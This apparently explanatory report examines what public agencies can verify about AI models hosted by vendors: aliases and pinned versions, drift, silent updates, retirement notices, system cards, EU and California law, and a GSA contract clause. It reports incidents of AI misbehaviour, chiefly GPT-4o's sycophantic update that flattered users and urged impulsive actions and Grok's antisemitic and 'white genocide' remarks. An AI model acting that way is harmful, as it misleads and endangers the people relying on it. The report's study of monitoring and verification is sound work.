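# What Public Agencies Can Verify About AI Models They Procure but Do Not Host

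## How an agency reaches a model it does not host

Public agencies use large language models, programs that write text by predicting it one piece at a time, to summarise case files, draft letters and answer questions about their own rules. Many agencies buy access to a model that runs on servers owned by a vendor or a cloud company. Staff send text to the model over a network, and it returns text. A model used this way is a *hosted model*.

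Buying access spares the agency the cost of specialised machines, and it is the only way to use a model whose developer does not release it, but the agency never holds a copy of the model. An agency that installs ordinary software can keep a copy of the program and compute its hash, a short string of characters that changes whenever any part of the file changes. If today's hash matches the one from the day of approval, the program is the same. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, argue that hosted AI does not allow this kind of check. A public model name leads to a service that the provider assembles when a request arrives and changes on its own schedule, often without changing the name. An agency that tested such a service thoroughly in March has no hash to compare in September, so it needs another way to learn whether the March results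 still describe what its staff are using.

### One request, from the caseworker's screen and back

Suppose a caseworker in a benefits office asks whether a self-employed tenant must file three months of bank statements. The caseworker types the question into an application supplied by an *integrator*, a contractor that assembles a system from other companies' components and often holds the agency's contract. The application first searches the agency's policy manual and attaches passages that look relevant, a step called *retrieval*. It places a *system prompt* before the question, which gives standing instructions that the caseworker does not see, such as to answer only from the attached passages. It adds the name of a model and a few settings, then sends everything to an API, an interface through which one program calls another.

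The bundle arrives at a cloud host. A filter, often a small classifier model, may check it for forbidden content and block it. A router chooses which machine will handle it and, in some services, which model. Serving software on that machine groups it with other customers' requests into a *batch* and runs the batch through the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers the model learned in training. A second filter may check the answer before it leaves the host. The integrator's application receives the answer, may trim it or add links to the manual, and displays it to the caseworker, who sees none of this processing.

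Everything on this route that shapes the answer makes up the *serving configuration*. Contracts differ, but control usually falls out roughly as follows.

| Layer | What it does | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Turn the input into probabilities for the next piece of text | Model developer |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions | Integrator; the developer or host may add its own |
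| Retrieval | Supplies documents to answer from | Integrator or agency |
| Filters | Block, flag or divert requests and answers | Developer and cloud host, sometimes with settings for the customer |
| Router | Picks the machine, the region or the model | Cloud host or developer, sometimes also the integrator |
| Sampling settings | Govern how much chance enters the choice of words | Integrator, within limits that the host sets |
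| Serving software | Runs the weights and groups requests | Whoever operates the servers |
| Hardware | Does the arithmetic | Whoever operates the servers |

How a hosted model behaves depends on the software around the weights as well as the weights themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, that have the same weights. Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. Fable 5, the general release, has classifiers that detect subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, and when the cybersecurity classifiers trigger, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. On those subjects Fable 5 scores about as well as Opus 4.8, and elsewhere about as well as Mythos 5. A buyer of Fable 5 who relied on Mythos 5's cybersecurity results would therefore be badly misled.

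A single product name can lead to different configurations for different customers. Ristea and Mavroudis express this as r(i; c) = s, where i is the identifier, usually the model name; c is the context of the request, including its time, region, account tier and host; and s is the configuration that handles the request. The name is stable over a set of contexts only if they all give the same s. Staged rollouts, regional deployments and account-specific policy layers break that condition. If an agency's testers used a trial account in one region, their evidence is about that account and region and may not apply to the production account.

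The chain of companies between an agency and a model can also be longer than the contract suggests. On 20 July 2026 GitHub (2026), a platform for software developers, told its customers that the "upstream provider" for GPT 5.3 Codex, a coding model, was returning intermittent errors. GitHub was rerouting traffic automatically and waiting for that provider to confirm a fix, so the company the customers paid did not control the repair. An agency that reaches a model through an integrator, which uses a cloud host, is even further removed from the company making the repair. It would want to know in advance whether rerouted requests go to another copy of the same model or to a different one.

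### Tokens, temperature and model names

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score of token i, the probability of choosing that token is

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all tokens j and T is the *temperature*, a setting that the caller can often choose. Suppose only two tokens are in play, "yes" with a score of 2 and "no" with a score of 1. At temperature 1 the model picks "yes" 73% of the time. At 0.5 the figure is 88%, and at 0.1 "no" almost never appears. A temperature of zero means, in effect, that the software always takes the top token.

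The *log probability* of a token is the logarithm of its probability at temperature 1. Here, it is about −0.31 for "yes" and −1.31 for "no". Log probabilities give an outside checker much more information than the text does. Two versions of a model may both answer "yes" while their log probabilities differ in the second decimal place.

The model name in the request also matters. An *alias* is a general name that the provider may point at a newer version, so a customer who uses one in effect agrees to updates. A *pinned version* is a dated name that the provider says will keep pointing at the same model. Pinning is better for an agency that has to stand by its test results, but it depends on the provider's promise, and filters or serving software can change while the dated name stays the same. Ristea and Mavroudis followed OpenAI's own configuration labels for two months and found no name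 stable enough to rely on, including dated ones.

### Why the same request can get two answers

An agency can send the same question twice and get two different answers even if nobody has changed the model. The most common reason is sampling. At any temperature above zero, the software draws each token at random. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one different draw early on can change the rest of the answer.

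Setting the temperature to zero removes random sampling but not all of the variation. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe two other causes in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Other customers' requests in the same batch can change the order in which a computer adds numbers, and because it rounds as it adds, this can slightly change the scores. Successive requests may also run on different graphics processors or software, which round differently. Over two weeks in August 2025, the team repeatedly sent the letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and recorded the log probabilities it returned. The value for a given token fluctuated around an average.

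A variation of that size usually doesn't change which token ranks first, but it can when two tokens are almost tied. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that inputs producing such near-ties were easy to find on most of the commercial services tested, at the lowest temperature available. A model that is finely balanced on an eligibility question may well behave the same way, answering "yes" in the morning and "no" in the afternoon even though nothing has been altered.

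For this reason, "unchanged" has to refer to the distribution of a model's responses rather than to identical answers. Chauvin and Le Merrer's team use a definition from earlier work, under which two services are the same if they give the same distribution of responses to every prompt. A buyer cannot check every prompt, but can send a fixed set of prompts many times and test whether the distribution of answers has changed more than chance would explain. Statistical change tests are based on this idea.

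### What the buyer can see

*Black-box access* is the ability only to send inputs and see outputs. An agency normally has this kind of access. It may also have the provider's documentation and perhaps a version label on each answer, but these are the provider's statements about the service and do not let the agency look inside it.

*Grey-box access* adds log probabilities, which only some services return. Chauvin and colleagues checked OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models from over 60 providers, and found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned log probabilities for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. These included endpoints for the GPT-4.1 series, all the available xAI models, and many models whose weights anyone can download. An agency with a choice of interfaces has a reason to prefer one that returns log probabilities, because they make later monitoring far cheaper.

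*White-box access* means having the weights and being able to examine the model's internal calculations. Developers of closed models do not give this to ordinary customers. Where the weights are public, an agency can download and inspect its own copy, but it cannot inspect the host's servers, so it still has only black-box access to the service it pays for. It can, however, compare the host's answers with those from its own copy, which the buyer of a closed model cannot do.

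### Different events behind "the model changed"

When staff complain that the model has changed, one of several possible causes is a *silent update*, a change to the serving configuration that nobody tells the customer about. A clear example came in May 2025, when the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, was changed without the approval of even xAI's own reviewers.

*Drift* is a change that a customer measures over time in how a model behaves under an unchanged name, whatever the cause and whether or not the provider intended it. In 2025, for example, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic made its models' answers worse, although nobody had set out to alter them. A provider can also replace its serving software without telling anyone and cause no drift that a customer could detect.

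A *provider-side safety change* is a vendor's change to what the model refuses, filters, flags or sends to another model. Anthropic made one to Fable 5 within days of the model's release on 9 June 2026. At launch, Fable 5 had a safeguard against helping to build rival frontier models, which Anthropic had designed to be invisible. According to an extract from the original system card published by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness by methods such as modifying the prompt or steering the model's internal activity. Users would get a weaker answer without being told. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers objected loudly, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, and the company apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. By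 11 June, Anthropic had added a correction to the card stating that flagged requests would go to an Opus model instead. Anthropic had disclosed the original safeguard in one paragraph of a 319-page document, but customers could not have known from the answers alone when it applied.

*Substitution* means serving a different model from the one named in the contract, for some or all requests. A host might run a quantised copy, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory, or switch to a lighter model at busy hours. Chauvin and Le Merrer's team say providers might do either quietly, but they don't accuse any particular company. Announced fallback is a harder case. If a contract names Fable 5 but does not cover fallback, the agency will receive an Opus model whenever a classifier triggers, and the two sides could reasonably disagree about whether that is a breach.

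All of these can happen without bad faith, and Ristea and Mavroudis treat routine maintenance as the ordinary case. They also describe a hostile case in which a provider changes the configuration, then tunes the new one to reproduce the old answers to questions it expects a checker to ask. Unlimited queries through the API may not help against such a provider. An agency can partly defend itself by keeping its test questions out of public view, though the provider still receives every question it sends.

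### How changes came to light in 2025 and 2026

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) provisionally attributes this to several training changes that together weakened the signal that had limited flattery. One of the changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before launch, automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had generally looked good, but some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to release the update.

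Over the weekend, OpenAI saw the problem clearly from user feedback and internal signals. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday as a stopgap and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, the same name had referred to the old model, the new model, the new model with different instructions, and the old model again. OpenAI had not announced the update proactively because it expected the effect to be subtle. This is a problem for anyone who plans to rely on notice of "material" changes, because the provider would decide which changes are material, and here OpenAI judged wrongly.

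Grok's problems that year came from its instructions. In February, according to PolitiFact, users of the social network X discovered that someone had manipulated Grok's responses about who spreads misinformation so that it would not name Elon Musk, xAI's owner. In May, the chatbot began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects, and users shared screenshots. xAI said in a statement reproduced by VentureBeat that an unauthorised change to the prompt had bypassed its code review at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The company promised round-the-clock monitoring and began publishing its system prompts.

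In July Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. This time xAI blamed an update to code upstream of the chatbot, which had restored outdated instructions and was live for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) gives the company's account that staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and then tested the instructions piece by piece to find the lines responsible. One of those lines told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Willison found that this line was missing from the prompt history xAI had been publishing since May. xAI updated that history by hand, so it could fall behind what the servers were running.

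Infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers in 2025 and went undetected for weeks, according to Chauvin and colleagues. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. They included routing errors that sent requests to misconfigured servers. Users' complaints about worse answers prompted an investigation.

A fault that affects only some requests is hard to test for. If a router spread requests at random and 16% of them went wrong, a run of 20 test questions would miss the fault only about 3% of the time. If 1% went wrong, the same run would miss it about 82% of the time. Even when a test question hits the fault, the tester may not recognise it, because a somewhat worse answer looks much like ordinary variation. A few hundred caseworkers asking different questions about different files are also much less likely to see a pattern than the vast public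 that can notice and complain about faults in a consumer chatbot.

The nearest parallel from 2026 is a run of complaints that spring about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three separate changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, with a notice inside the product, and it reversed this on 7 April. On 26 March it shipped an efficiency measure with a bug that made the assistant forget its earlier reasoning, which it fixed on 10 April. On 16 April, after weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, it added a system prompt instruction to keep answers short. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April, after broader tests found a 3% drop in quality on one evaluation. Because each change affected different users at different times, the complaints looked at first like normal variation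 in feedback. Anthropic's own evaluations also did not initially reproduce the problems. The company credits users who sent in specific, reproducible examples.

None of this affected the API. An agency that bought Claude Code for its programmers but ran its checks through the API, which is easier to automate, would have found no problems throughout. The forgetting bug was even harder to catch because it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Human and automated code review missed it, as did several layers of software tests. A test suite that opened a new session for every question would also have missed it, even when run through Claude Code itself.

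## What version names and provider documents establish

An agency's easiest check is to read what the provider has published about the model. Each document covers only some of the layers that affect an answer.

### What a pinned name promises

Anthropic tells developers that it "does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID" and that any updated version gets a new ID. Judging by Fable 5, "configuration" does not include the safety filters. Within days of the model's launch, Anthropic announced a change in how the service handled flagged requests, yet Anthropic's *Model deprecations* still lists the model under its original name, claude-fable-5.

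Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's and other developers' models through its cloud, Azure. It states that once a model is generally available, the stage meant for production use, the model's weights and APIs are fixed and security patches to the runtime don't affect outputs. Microsoft repeats this for Azure Government, its separate cloud for US public bodies. The statement doesn't cover content filters, routing or any prompt the host adds. The claim about patches is best read as a statement of intent, since a change of serving software can be enough to change which token a model picks when two are almost equally likely.

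The form of a model's name doesn't show whether it is pinned to a fixed version. In Anthropic's older scheme, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated version, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is pinned despite having the same form. In May 2026 Google Cloud listed gemini-2.5-pro both as a stable model and as an "auto-updated alias" pointing to that model. Some models have no pinned version. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked for a dated version of gpt-5-chat-latest so that published research results would stay reproducible. An agency should therefore ask whether the name of the model it is buying is pinned and keep the answer in writing.

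### Two months of OpenAI's configuration labels

Ristea and Mavroudis measured how consistently a version name refers to the same underlying system in practice. They used system_fingerprint, a short code that OpenAI's API returned with each answer. OpenAI said the code identified the backend configuration that served the request, and advised developers to treat a new value as a sign that the underlying system had changed.

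Between 11 March and 10 May 2026 they collected 69,600 fingerprints, 11,600 for each of six model names. Each measurement consisted of 100 identical requests to one name, with roughly two measurements a day per name. The fingerprint depends partly on the customer's settings, so they fixed the prompt, the temperature (at zero), the maximum length and the seed, a number that determines the random draws. They also used one account and one network address throughout. Any remaining variation therefore came from OpenAI's side.

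| Model name | Kind | Distinct fingerprints | Share of the commonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | Alias | 223 | 7.2% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Pinned | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4o | Alias | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Pinned | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Pinned | 77 | 14.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Pinned | 37 | 18.8% |

Even the most stable model name returned several different fingerprints. Two randomly chosen requests to gpt-4o-2024-05-13 would return different fingerprints at least 81% of the time, and two to gpt-4.1 at least 92% of the time, because the chance of a match can't exceed the share of the most common fingerprint. An agency that investigated every new fingerprint would therefore be investigating constantly.

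The fingerprints did contain some information. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 of them with gpt-4o-2024-08-06, or 94% of those seen under the pinned name, and OpenAI's documentation confirms that the alias pointed to that version at the time. The two gpt-4.1 names overlapped similarly, while the other two pinned names shared no fingerprints with any other name. If the whole set under one name had been replaced overnight, that would have been much stronger evidence of a new model than a single unfamiliar fingerprint.

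A new fingerprint shows that something in the serving stack differs. The difference could be a software release or another type of processor, with the model's weights and behaviour unchanged. OpenAI has not published what goes into the fingerprint, and the study counted fingerprints without comparing the answers that came with them. This limits its conclusion, because Ristea and Mavroudis define a name as unstable only when it leads to "materially different" configurations, and all thirty-seven fingerprints might represent trivial variants. The study does show that a customer cannot tell whether the differences are material.

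### Bound and unbound claims

Suppose an agency's March report records that a model answered 94 of 100 eligibility questions correctly. Anyone who relies on the report in September assumes that some configuration really scored 94 and that staff are still using it. Ristea and Mavroudis call a claim *bound* if the second assumption holds. The name must be stable, in the sense given earlier, across every context in which people rely on the claim, and it must still refer to an existing configuration. Otherwise the claim is *unbound*.

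A bound claim can still be false if it comes from a badly designed test of a stable system. The agency's 94 may still be accurate in September, but if the claim is unbound, nobody can establish that from the name.

Whether a claim is bound also depends on how broadly it is applied. The same result might be bound when applied to one account on one afternoon, but not when applied across three regions over a year. Recording the time, region, account and host with every test result shows later readers how narrow the evidence is. Ristea and Mavroudis see two options for an auditor whose certificate is no longer bound: repeat the audit on a fixed schedule whether or not anything has changed, or treat every interaction as possibly involving an uncertified system. They consider both burdensome. Only the first is practical for an agency with a working service.

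Taken literally, the definition is also stricter than most agencies need. A benefits office can accept a new processor driver if the answers stay as good. It needs to know whether the model's behaviour has stayed within the limits the office set, which a version name cannot show. The agency can check a pinned name only by testing, unless it has attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about what it has loaded.

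### Identifiers that current interfaces return

OpenAI has marked system_fingerprint as deprecated, and its newer Responses API doesn't return the field, so a new monitoring plan should not depend on it. Responses usually still include the model's name and a request identifier. Both are worth logging, because the name can show which version an alias pointed to, and the agency can give the vendor the identifier to look up when disputing an answer. Neither describes the filters, prompts or machines involved.

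Cloud hosts also publish each model's retirement status in a form that software can read. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to many developers' models through Bedrock. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, a program can check through Bedrock whether a model is active, in its notice period (which AWS calls "Legacy") or at the end of its life. Microsoft offers a similar query, but its API uses "Deprecated" for a model that is no longer available, while its documentation uses the word for a model that still works for existing customers.

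### From retirement notice to shutdown

On 30 September 2026, Anthropic notified developers that it would retire claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 on 30 November, 61 days later. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. The next notice period, for Claude Opus 4.5, ran from 23 November to 22 January, 60 days that included the year-end holidays. Because requests to a retired model fail, an agency has to test the successor, rewrite any prompts that no longer work and get the change approved within the notice period.

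The successor may not accept the same requests either. Anthropic's API version dated 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets a temperature, and earlier versions reject non-default temperatures for Anthropic's newer models. Google deprecated the same setting in July. An agency whose acceptance tests specify temperature zero may be unable to repeat them on the successor.

The notice may not reach the agency either. Anthropic posts it online and emails customers with active deployments on its own API. It tells customers who use a cloud platform to check the dates themselves, and an agency that uses the model through an integrator may have no account with Anthropic or the cloud provider.

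Resellers can also withdraw a model before its developer does, so a developer's "not sooner than" date doesn't guarantee availability to customers who buy through a reseller. GitHub (2026) announced on 31 July, four weeks before Anthropic gave notice, that it would drop Sonnet 4.5 on 1 September. *Scheduled for Retirement*, published by the German company T-Systems, gives 30 November 2026 as the last day the company will offer Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic's earliest retirement date for that model is 30 June 2027.

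OpenAI's 2026 round of retirements was slower. *Deprecation notice*, a forum post, reproduces an email in which OpenAI told developers it would shut down a set of older models over the following three to six months. The first batch, due on 23 July, included several dated versions.

| Service | Notice | Requests after retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | At least 60 days | Fail |
| OpenAI's own API | Three to six months in the 2026 round | Lose access |
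| Azure, commercial | At least 60 days | Standard deployments go to a successor by default |
| Azure Government | At least 60 days | Standard deployments go to a successor where a matching one exists |
| Bedrock, models launched since 7 September 2026 | Six months for most, 45 days for the rest | Fail |
| Google Cloud | Date announced once the next stable version is out | Typically fail |
| Google's Gemini API | Varies | Go to a successor in several recent cases |

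These periods have exceptions. Microsoft may retire a model sooner over security or compliance problems, and it grants no extensions. For one model, GPT-6.1 Sol, AWS follows OpenAI's terms, which include exceptions for safety or compliance. AWS also warns that existing customers may lose access to a model during its notice period if they don't use it for 15 days. This could affect an agency that keeps an older model in reserve, or one whose service is busy only in tax season.

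Microsoft makes a successor model available in Azure Government only about 30 days before the old one retires, so customers there have less than the full 60 days to test it. Agencies can try it in the commercial cloud from about 90 days before retirement, but those that must keep their case files in the government cloud would have to test with invented ones. A model's usual 18-month life also starts at its commercial launch, so one that reaches Azure Government six months later has about a year left.

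The last column of the table matters most for verification because automatic replacement keeps the service running, and staff may never notice the change. A failed request is disruptive, but the agency learns at once that its approved model is gone. On 31 March 2026, Microsoft retired the 13 May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Standard deployments in its commercial cloud moved to gpt-5.1, while those in Azure Government moved to gpt-4.1 where a match was available. OpenAI was still serving the original version that spring, when Ristea and Mavroudis were collecting its fingerprints. Customers who had chosen the same dated version could be using any of three models, depending on where they had bought it.

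Microsoft lets customers set a standard deployment to "NoAutoUpgrade", so that it stops working when its model version is retired instead of switching to another version. An agency that has to approve a model before using it should choose that setting and put the retirement date in its calendar.

### Reading a change log

On 8 October 2026, Google announced in its Gemini API change log that requests for gemini-3.7-flash were now going to gemini-3.8-flash. It had released the older model eight weeks earlier, on 13 August. The log contains no earlier warning, though Google may have given one elsewhere. On 16 November, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed gemini-3.7-flash among the models supported on its enterprise service. An agency that read the log for the wrong service would have been mistaken about whether its own service still offered gemini-3.7-flash.

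A provider can also change its plans for a model soon after giving assurances about it. On 18 September, Google wrote that its 2.5 models were not deprecated and that it would serve them "until further notice". Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, shows that on 2 November Google said it would redirect gemini-2.5-pro requests to gemini-3.8-flash from 1 December and charge the gemini-3.8-flash price.

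Providers edit existing entries on these pages as well as adding new ones. Anthropic's deprecation history has an entry dated 4 September 2024 that recommends claude-haiku-4-5-20251001, a model whose name includes a date more than a year later. Updated recommendations help customers migrating today, but the page no longer records what Anthropic told its customers in 2024. An agency that may need to prove what it was told should save a dated copy of each page it relies on.

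A provider changelog with no new entry is weak evidence that nothing has changed, because changelogs mostly cover new models, new features and retirements. OpenAI didn't proactively announce its sycophantic GPT-4o update, and xAI's published prompt history for Grok was incomplete.

### System cards as evidence

A *system card* is a developer's report on how it tested a model and what it found. Cards are useful because few agencies have the resources to repeat this testing. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and had another AI model review them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including lying and flattery. A card can give an agency sufficient reason to rule a model out, and can show it where to concentrate its own tests.

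A provider's document is much weaker evidence that a particular service is fit for use. The developer chooses the tests, so the document will omit problems the developer didn't think to test for. OpenAI's launch tests for GPT-4o, for example, did not cover sycophancy. The results also apply only to the configuration tested. Sonnet 5.5 engaged even-handedly across viewpoints considerably more often on claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, where the system prompt directs it to do so. An agency that uses the model through the API supplies its own prompt and may get neither result.

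Older Anthropic documentation stated that models with the same snapshot date were identical on all platforms. That is useful for a buyer on someone else's cloud, but it doesn't establish what filters the host has added. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that a safety result from the original service doesn't carry over to another host without independent evidence that the two are equivalent.

For each result that influenced a purchase, the agency should ask the vendor which system prompt and safeguards the test used and whether the production service uses the same ones. It should also note the card's date, since developers revise cards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's.

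### What the law makes developers document

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of newly released general-purpose models to keep a technical file for regulators. Regulators can request the file, and the Commission can also inspect the model. Developers must also provide documents to *downstream providers*, the companies that build the model into their own AI systems. These documents must give the companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. The required contents include the intended tasks, the acceptable-use policy, the release date, the architecture and number of parameters, the technical means of integration and some information about the training data. Free, open-source models are largely exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

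Article 53 entitles integrators to these documents, but not agencies that only use a finished application, which the Act calls *deployers*. An agency that builds its own application on a model, or has one built and puts it into service under its own name, may itself count as a provider and could then ask the developer directly. Other agencies depend on what the integrator agrees to share. The only part every developer must publish is a summary of the content used for training.

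Even an agency that obtained all the documents would learn little about its own service. The developer must keep them up to date, but they need not record every change to routing, filters or system prompts, and the developer may protect trade secrets. If an application helps decide who receives public benefits, the Act's rules on high-risk systems will also require its provider to give deployers instructions for use, including the system's known limits. Those instructions will describe the application as a whole.

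In California the equivalent information is public. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report gives the release date, the supported languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card can serve as the report. Any agency can read the report, but only California's Attorney General can sue for civil penalties if a developer fails to publish one.

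SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and justify changes to it, and its reporting duty covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This is narrower than Ristea and Mavroudis's summary, which says developers must disclose and justify any substantial modification to an AI system. The law also doesn't define "substantially modified", so the developer is the first to decide whether a change qualifies. A developer could decide that a new filter, a shorter system prompt or a compressed copy of the weights doesn't require a new report, even though any of these could change the answer a caseworker gets.

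## Contract terms in the United States

Where the law leaves developers to decide which changes to report, a contract can give the agency rights of its own.

Tests through an API can show that a model's answers have changed, but they rarely show why, and they don't cover the days between runs. The vendor's engineers often have this information. A contract can require the vendor to share it by a deadline, let the agency test the service its staff use, and keep records that the agency can request later. A vendor that knowingly bills the US government while hiding a breach serious enough to affect payment risks triple damages under the False Claims Act. An employee who exposes the breach can receive a share of the money, so the agency may learn from an insider about a change that its own tests would have missed.

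The most detailed American terms are in GSAR 552.239-7001, a clause written by the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies use to make purchases.

### From the March draft to the October clause

GSA issued its first draft of the AI clause on 6 March 2026, soon after the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic", as Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes it. GSA planned to add the clause that spring to the Multiple Award Schedule, its standing catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. After suppliers asked for more time, GSA extended the comment deadline from 20 March to 3 April, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*. It then also left the clause out of the next catalogue update, on 4 June.

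A heavily revised draft followed on 17 June. GSA held a listening session in July and received more than 75 comments by the 3 August deadline. At the end of September it issued the final wording as a *class deviation*, which lets GSA depart from its own acquisition regulation for a whole class of contracts before completing a formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that contracting officers, the officials who sign and manage contracts, could use the clause at once and had to use it from 19 October. They may, but need not, add it to existing contracts. An agency that signed a contract last year may therefore have none of the rights described below until its contracting officer negotiates them.

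The wording may change again. The law firm Wiley, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), expected GSA to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule in an update called Refresh 34, scheduled for 6 November, with formal rulemaking to follow. As of October, GSA had not scheduled the rulemaking. Contracts signed a year apart could contain different versions under the same clause number, so an agency should check the text in its own contract.

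The clause covers purchases of chatbots, agents, document tools and similar products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It doesn't cover a contractor's internal use of AI. GSA did not plan to publish a line-by-line comparison of the versions. The terms that matter most for verification changed as follows.

| Term | March draft | October clause |
|---|---|---|
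| Access to a successor model | Reasonable effort to give 30 days for a major version, 15 for a minor one | The same periods, with a weaker duty when a third party retires the model |
| Notice of a harmful change | Within 7 days of identifying it | Within 7 days, and the change itself must also be "material" |
| Tools for the government's tests | Contractor must provide them | Contractor must make best efforts |
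| Records of routing and intermediate steps | Required, with the reason for each routing decision | Required as far as the system performs and records these functions |
| Flow-down | Contractor answers for every company that provides the AI | Applies to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Suspension | Until performance issues are resolved | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, no cap | At most 25% of the affected order |

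The March column comes from the full text of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). That draft also said that the AI must not refuse work because of a vendor's discretionary policies.

### Time to test a successor

Before a contractor discontinues or replaces a model, it must use reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the successor and its documentation while the old model is still running. In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, a commentary for private buyers, Zava (2026) treats this as the part most worth copying. An agency with access to both models can put the same questions to each on the same day. Once the old model is gone, the agency can compare the successor only with stored results, and it may be unable to tell whether a difference comes from the model or from some other change since those results were recorded.

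The minimum period is 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. Fifteen calendar days include only ten or eleven working days, which leaves little time to run the tests, have staff read the doubtful answers and get a decision signed. Zava advises asking when the window opens and which endpoint the team can call. An agency might specify that the period starts on the day its first test request succeeds. Otherwise, an account that doesn't work until the second week would use up half of a 15-day window.

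The March draft didn't define "major" or "minor", and developers number their models as they like. Google's redirection of gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash looks minor from the version numbers, but it could affect a benefits office more than a major version change would. If a provider changes the model and keeps the name, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic GPT-4o, a contractor could argue that there was no successor and therefore no window. The contract term is useful for announced replacements but gives little protection against silent updates.

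"Reasonable efforts" can also fail. A contractor that asked the developer for early access and was turned down has probably met its duty, even though the agency has tested nothing. The agency can at least ask for evidence of the effort, such as the dated request and the developer's reply. It will usually notice if access never arrives, unless it doesn't know that a replacement is coming, which could easily happen on a service that moves customers to a successor automatically.

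Vendors can also withdraw the tools that customers use to test models. OpenAI scheduled its Evals dashboard and API to shut down on 30 November 2026, the same day Anthropic had chosen to retire Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team that used OpenAI's tools to assess Sonnet's replacement would have had to rebuild its testing system during the evaluation window.

### When another company sets the retirement date

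The October clause has a weaker rule for cases where a third party controls a model's retirement. The contractor must notify the agency within five business days of receiving the third party's notice and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available. The March draft had no such exception. The concession is sensible because an integrator can't keep Anthropic's or Google's servers running, but it will apply to most agencies that buy through an integrator.

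When a contractor is slow to tell its agency that a model will be retired, the effect depends on how much notice the contractor received. Anthropic gave 61 days' notice for Sonnet 4.5, so a contractor could have waited seven days and left its agency with 54. For the models on Amazon's Bedrock that come with only 45 days' notice, a delay of five business days would leave about 38. In Azure Government, a successor appears only about 30 days before the old model retires, so any delay by the contractor shortens the 30-day test period.

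A contractor may also never be sent a notice. Anthropic leaves customers on cloud platforms to check its retirement dates themselves, so a contractor that uses Claude through one could say, perhaps sincerely, that nobody had notified it and that the five days had not begun. If there is another reseller in between, its delay adds to the problem. An agency can mostly solve this by starting the period on the day the developer publishes the date, and by checking the developer's page itself, which takes a few minutes a month. Zava would also ask to see the upstream notice alongside the contractor's proposed migration dates.

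Some integrators switch their customers to a new model when they retire an old one. According to *Now LLM Service updates*, the workflow software company ServiceNow retired Claude Sonnet 4.0 from its service in June 2026 and automatically redirected its use to Claude 4.5. This spares customers an outage, but an agency that had approved Sonnet 4.0 would then be using a model it might never have tested.

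### Notice that the service has got worse

Even when no model is being retired, the contractor must also report any "material change that materially increases" biased output, weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes answers less truthful or the system less capable. The contractor has seven calendar days to describe the change, its purpose, how it was evaluated and what harm the evaluation found. Such a notice would be more informative than a statistical alarm because it would include the cause.

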